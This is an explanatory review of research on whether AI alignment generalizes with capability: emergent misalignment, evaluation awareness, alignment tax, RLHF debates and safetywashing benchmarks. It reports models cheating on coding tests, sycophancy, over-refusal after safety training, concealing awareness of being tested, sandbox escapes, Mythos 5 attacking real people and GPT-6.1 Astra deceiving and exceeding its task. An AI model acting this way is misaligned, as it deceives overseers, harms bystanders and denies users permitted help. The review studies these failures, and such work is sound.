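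Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how far their scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1. One model had already gone through reinforcement learning that rewarded good conduct, and the other had received no reinforcement learning.

| Evaluation | Fall without earlier reinforcement learning | Fall after reinforcement learning for good conduct |
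|---|---|---|
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and behaviour | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became much worse at health advice, as intended. The first also became much worse at everything else, while the second behaved mostly as before outside medicine. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so any long course of it might have had this protective effect.

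Emergent misalignment gives some support to both sides. If misbehaviour spreads from code to medical advice, the model has learned conduct as something general, much as it learns a skill, and good conduct might spread in the same way. But a small, apparently unrelated change in training can also damage the model's conduct in general, while leaving it competent enough to deceive people and exploit a reward. Soares's argument requires goals to be easier to dislodge than abilities, and in these experiments they appear to be.

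A model's score on one alignment test weakly predicts its score on another. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared many such tests across OpenAI models and found an average correlation of only 0.107, where 1 is perfect agreement. The strongest common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. Different kinds of good conduct therefore have something in common, but a model that scores well on honesty may not score well on accepting correction.

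### Good behaviour that spreads, and some that does not

The main experiment in the same OpenAI study tested whether good conduct generalizes as bad conduct does. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations about health, and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. In one example from their wider dataset, a user cannot find a study on turmeric and Crohn's disease that the model supposedly cited earlier. In a good answer, the model withdraws the claim and offers only information the user can check. A comparison model received the same amount of training, all on ordinary data.

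The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 percentage points across all 19. Fourteen of the gains were statistically significant, and so was one loss. Some of the evaluations use programming problems that a model can pass only by cheating. On one of these, training on medical conversations raised the score for not cheating from 0.136 to 0.400, a large improvement, though the model still cheated often. A separate model trained on good conduct in every field except health and science also improved on health evaluations.

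Jagadeesh and colleagues tested several less interesting explanations, using a model trained on good conduct in all twelve of their fields:

- The conversations themselves might have helped, whatever the model learned from them. But when the researchers used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly. Rewarding good conduct improved seven of them.
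- The model might simply have refused more requests. It did refuse more, in 23.9% of cases on the alignment evaluations compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model, and in 2.7% of everyday conversations compared with 1.5%. But it also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused.
- The model might have learned to recognise tests. The researchers checked this with 16 evaluations built from real use, and it did better on 14 of them.

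The last answer is weaker than it looks because the average gain on evaluations built from real use was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 points across all 53 evaluations. Evaluations built from real use may be harder to improve on, or part of the larger gain may depend on how artificial the other tests seem. The results don't show which explanation is right, and the researchers accept that evaluation awareness may have contributed.

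A second OpenAI study, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), had a much less encouraging result. It tested the idea that models misbehave partly because their training data contains so many stories about AIs misbehaving. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One copy went through midtraining, an extra stage after pretraining, on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well. The second was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave badly, and the third skipped the stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

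On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. In more realistic chat tests, the difference mostly disappeared. The model trained on documents about good AIs did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set, perhaps because the documents made alignment more prominent. When the models acted as agents over several steps, their average scores did not differ significantly.

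Later training on mathematics and programming had a larger effect than the documents. It improved the models' scores on nearly all the chat tests, even though it did not reward good conduct. This fits the idea that alignment can improve along with capability, but it also shows how easily later training can erase the effects of earlier training.

The two studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why one effect spread and the other faded. Most obviously, the first rewarded a model for its own behaviour, while the second trained one on text about the behaviour of other AIs. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too little text, and that other kinds of document might work better.

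Training a model on documents can have a lasting effect when training on behaviour follows. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on documents that gave different reasons for the same taste in cheese, one based on affordability and the other on American culture. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The copy given the affordability explanation preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and fashion, while the other took more pro-American political positions. In a test of AI agents facing replacement, combining this document training with ordinary alignment training reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another.

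The cheese experiment illustrates Yudkowsky's point that the same good behaviour in training is compatible with different values. It also supports his critics, because the researchers chose which values the model would learn from that behaviour. They could do so because they knew both possible sets of values in advance and could test for them.

### Recent models and evaluation awareness

By late 2026 there was also some evidence from the most capable models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step above" its September model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the new model was also better at finding software flaws and less prone to leaving the restricted environments in which Anthropic tested it,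 so misbehaviour on that measure fell as capability rose.

Progress before that had been uneven. In July 2026, during a security evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the more capable Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents had left the company less certain. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk was still low.

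Pope and Belrose would expect better scores, but Soares also expected alignment to look good before a sharp left turn. Evaluation awareness also makes the scores hard to interpret. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, and its score is then weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. More capable models tend to be better at recognising tests, so their scores could improve even if their goals did not. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains why the models after Mythos 5 behaved better.

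Awareness is common. In one of AISI's tests before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Considering the question does not necessarily change what a model does, so Anthropic uses a stricter measure, based on signs inside the model that awareness shaped a choice. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The blogger complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse. Without that information, nobody can correct the scores for awareness.

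Models do not always say when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Monitoring models in real use would help to settle the matter, but that is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found for AISI in December that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some of them faster than expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published with that study, states that "alignment is not solved".

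Awareness of being tested can also make a model's behaviour look worse than it is, if the model does something harmful because it thinks that nobody is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this possibility after the July incident by running simulated versions of the evaluation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. This is the gap between understanding and caring that MIRI's researchers had in mind when they answered Barnett. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the situation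 as a simulation.

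## Whether alignment costs capability, adds to it, or can be measured apart from it

An alignment tax is the capability, money or time that developers give up to align a system. If alignment training makes the system more capable, the tax is negative. Early measurements found both positive and negative taxes.

### From a tax to a bonus

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that modest alignment measures did not harm the performance of large models. Results were more mixed for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and used RLHF to train versions of GPT-3. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights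 to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time.

But RLHF also made the models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. They greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original pretraining into the RLHF stage, and the contractors liked the resulting answers just as much.

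GPT-3, the larger model, had learned to continue text from the web and often failed to do what its user asked. The small model was less capable, but RLHF made its abilities easier to use. The preference for the small model therefore doesn't mean that it knew more than GPT-3.

A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that the alignment tax depended on model size. Anthropic applied RLHF to models with up to 52 billion weights and averaged their accuracy on seven language tests. The small models got worse, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion weights got better when the prompt had no worked examples and did about as well as before when it had some. This suggests that RLHF mostly brought out existing ability, since worked examples also show a model what kind of answer the user wants.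 RLHF also made models that Anthropic had already trained on code better at programming.

Bai and colleagues think large models kept their skills partly because they forget less when they learn something new. They warn that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions.

### Safety training and reasoning

A large alignment tax reappeared in 2025 in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. The responses were short, fixed refusals in one version and included long reasoning in the other. It then measured the model's accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and how often the model gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

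| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more capable and much more willing to answer harmful questions. Training it on short refusals then almost eliminated the harmful answers, but left it worse at the capability tests than it was before the reasoning training.

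Much of this damage seems to come from the choice of examples. Safety examples usually come from people or another model, so their style differs from the trained model's own. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, had a smaller reasoning model rewrite the examples in its own words, then trained it on them. Training on the original short refusals lowered its average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten ones lowered it only to 48.7%. The rewritten examples gave a lower average safety score, 96.3% instead of 99.5%. Ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests to Xie and colleagues that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. That fits Pope and Belrose's view of how models learn, although refusing harmful requests is only a small part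 of alignment.

Some of the alignment tax may have nothing to do with safety. Training on specialised subjects can also weaken a model's general abilities, and Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that smaller adjustments at each training step prevented much of this loss.

In November 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, presented a method that they say effectively eliminates the tax. At each training step, it calculates which change to the weights would most improve safety (s) and which would most improve reasoning (r). If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning:

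corrected safety change = s − [min(0, s·r) ÷ |r|²] r

Here s·r is negative when the changes conflict, and |r| is the size of the reasoning change. Suppose a network has only two weights, and raising the first by 1 would improve its reasoning. If the safety change would lower the first weight by 1 and raise the second by 2, the corrected change leaves the first unchanged and still raises the second by 2. This protects reasoning only approximately, because it assumes each step is small.

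Average scores on mathematics, programming and general knowledge rose slightly in models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion weights, and fell from 65.5 to 64.8 in one with 7 billion. A model with 671 billion weights fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on a general knowledge test. These losses are tiny compared with those Huang and colleagues found. But the share of harmless requests that the 7-billion model refused rose from 4.7% to 22.3%, even with extra training to prevent this. Users would notice these refusals, which a mathematics test doesn't measure. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that earlier remedies reduced the tax without quite removing it.

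Training for capability can also make a model less aligned. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, trained a small model to find greatest common divisors. In some of the examples, the model confirmed a user's proposed answer, which was always correct. The model improved at this task and at a related kind of arithmetic that the examples never mentioned, but it also became more sycophantic. It confirmed users' wrong answers about mathematics, capital cities and medicine, even on questions it answered correctly when asked directly.

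Azarbal and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding examples in which the model corrected users about capital cities. They tested seven ways of using such corrective examples, in this experiment and in a second one that tried to confine bad advice to medicine. Every method involved some tradeoff between alignment and capability or task performance. The best method simply penalized the model for departing from the original model's answers on the corrective examples. Corrections about capital cities did not stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers about divisors. That required corrections about divisors.

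This looks like a small case of what Soares predicts, because the arithmetic spread to new problems more easily than the correction did. But the sycophancy spread too, so the experiment doesn't show that dispositions fail to generalize. The researchers also chose training data with an obvious bias, and the sycophancy results varied widely between runs.

### Delay as a cost

The alignment tax can take the form of lost time, with no drop in score on any capability test. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The model did badly in alignment tests, showing a stronger tendency than earlier models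 to deceive and to exceed the limits of its task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

OpenAI had therefore paid to build a product it could not sell. A less cautious company could have avoided the loss by releasing the model anyway, and Jackson argues that a private company should not make that decision.

The episode is also evidence against the idea that alignment automatically improves with capability. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. If it was, OpenAI had made a model more capable and less aligned than the one before. This is only one case, and the reports describe expectations of the model, not its scores on capability tests.

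### Whether RLHF is capabilities research

A negative alignment tax benefits companies, but it is a problem for people who want more time to make AI safe. If alignment training makes AI more useful, it may also attract investment and speed up the development of dangerous systems.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, answered this charge in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can study how those solutions fail, and that more ambitious proposals use the same components. He thought RLHF was not yet very important commercially because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became profitable, and that avoiding it might have hidden how capable models were, making later progress more abrupt. He expected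 most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to being dangerous.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found the commercial claim baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was built for conversation, was easy to try, and came out before the public had noticed how good language models had become. He expected that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

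Habryka later pointed to Sydney, the erratic chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. He believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that the result was commercially unusable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since older models without RLHF repeated themselves less. Sydney is therefore weak evidence about what RLHF added.

Once Habryka and Christiano compared estimates, they disagreed less than it had seemed. Habryka was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment in 2023, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised a total that large by 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards powerful AI. He also worried that Google and Microsoft had begun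 to race each other.

Another critic, replying to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if others would have done it later, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This answer is sound, but it makes his case depend on what researchers did with the extra time. He conceded that most of the follow-up work had not gone well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected interesting results from models about a hundred times smaller than the work turned out to need, so researchers could have waited and worked on something else.

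Christiano never thought RLHF was a complete solution, and he wrote that progress on it should not automatically count as progress on alignment. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he warned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Forbes Australia, November 2026). He had defended the early work on RLHF partly because he hoped it would help researchers fix such failures.

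### Measuring alignment apart from capability

If more capable models also score better on safety benchmarks (standard tests), a company can build a bigger model and present the higher scores as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice and measures how many safety benchmarks allow it.

They began with each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average score and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. They then found the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most across the models. Each model's value on this combination is its capability score. Among 26 chat models, the component accounted for about 71% of the variation in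 benchmark scores.

An invented example with five models and two capability tests shows how this works:

| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Capability score | Moral quiz | Resisting flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | −2.12 | 45 | 80 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −0.35 | 60 | 85 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0 | 55 | 60 |
| D | 40 | 70 | 0.35 | 75 | 65 |
| E | 70 | 90 | 2.12 | 90 | 40 |

The average score is 40 in mathematics and 60 in knowledge, with a standard deviation of 20 on each test. Model A is therefore 1.5 standard deviations below average on both. Because the two tests are positively correlated, the first principal component weights them equally, at about 0.71 each, so A's capability score is 0.71 × (−1.5 − 1.5), or about −2.12.

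The last step compares the models' order on capability with their order on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models. On the moral quiz, only B and C are out of order, by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. On resisting flattery, the order is nearly reversed. The squared differences add up to 36, which gives a correlation of −0.8. A company could raise its quiz score just by making its model more capable, but doing so would probably lower its score on resisting flattery.

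Ren and colleagues scored every real benchmark so that higher meant safer, and treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. These are some of the results for chat models:

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Questions about long documents, used in research on supervising AI (QuALITY) | 0.888 |
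| Recognising what is morally acceptable (ETHICS) | 0.822 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.812 |
| Giving the kind of answers people like (MT-Bench) | 0.787 |
| Winning users' votes against other models (Chatbot Arena) | 0.621 |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.332 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.314 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.499 |
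| Not repeating a user's preferred answer (Sycophancy) | −0.668 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.875 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely correlated with capability. More capable models unsurprisingly gave more accurate answers to weapons-related questions, because a model that is better at biology is also better at the dangerous parts of it.

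Researchers can sometimes separate a safety property from capability by choosing a better way to score it. A well-calibrated model, for example, is right about 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, because it also rewards a model for being right more often. A measure that isolates the error in the model's confidence had a correlation of only 0.201.

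Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and that safety researchers concentrate on problems that making models bigger will not solve on its own. They also conclude that many distinctions between alignment to human preferences and capability are "distinctions without a difference", and they count Soares's claim about generalization among the intuitive arguments they distrust. Their correlations do not test that claim, because they compared different models on standard benchmarks, whereas Soares predicts what will happen to a model's goals when it becomes far more capable and meets situations unlike its training. Ren and colleagues accept that if dangerous edge cases persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them.

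### What a high correlation means

Pope, Belrose and Millidge's argument depends on the high correlations meaning that more capable models really are better aligned. Anthropic's early work gives this some support, because larger reward models became better at judging both helpfulness and harmlessness, but that result is only about judgement. The MIRI researchers' argument depends on the benchmarks measuring what models know about good behaviour rather than what they pursue.

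The ethics results favour MIRI's reading. Knowledge of everyday morality rose with capability, while ethical conduct in games and resistance to flattery fell. Ren and colleagues also noticed this pattern but warn against relying on it without measuring each new benchmark. The conduct tests are imperfect, since a model that plays a game better may gain more power in it without being more inclined to seek power.

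A third possibility is that newer models are both more capable and more heavily trained for safety, so the scores rise together although neither causes the other. This would be weak evidence for either view, although it would suggest that developers know how to raise the scores. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Ren and colleagues also found correlations with capability in 27 base models, which had not been trained to act as chatbots. The correlation was still 0.697 for TruthfulQA and 0.642 for MT-Bench. Sycophancy also worsened with capability in the base models, with a correlation of −0.656, so chatbot training cannot be the whole reason for that either.

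Researchers could separate these explanations by giving models of different sizes the same safety training, then testing their moral knowledge and conduct. If conduct improved with size as much as knowledge did, the optimists would have much better evidence than the existing correlations. The low correlations among OpenAI's alignment tests suggest the answer may differ from one kind of conduct to another.
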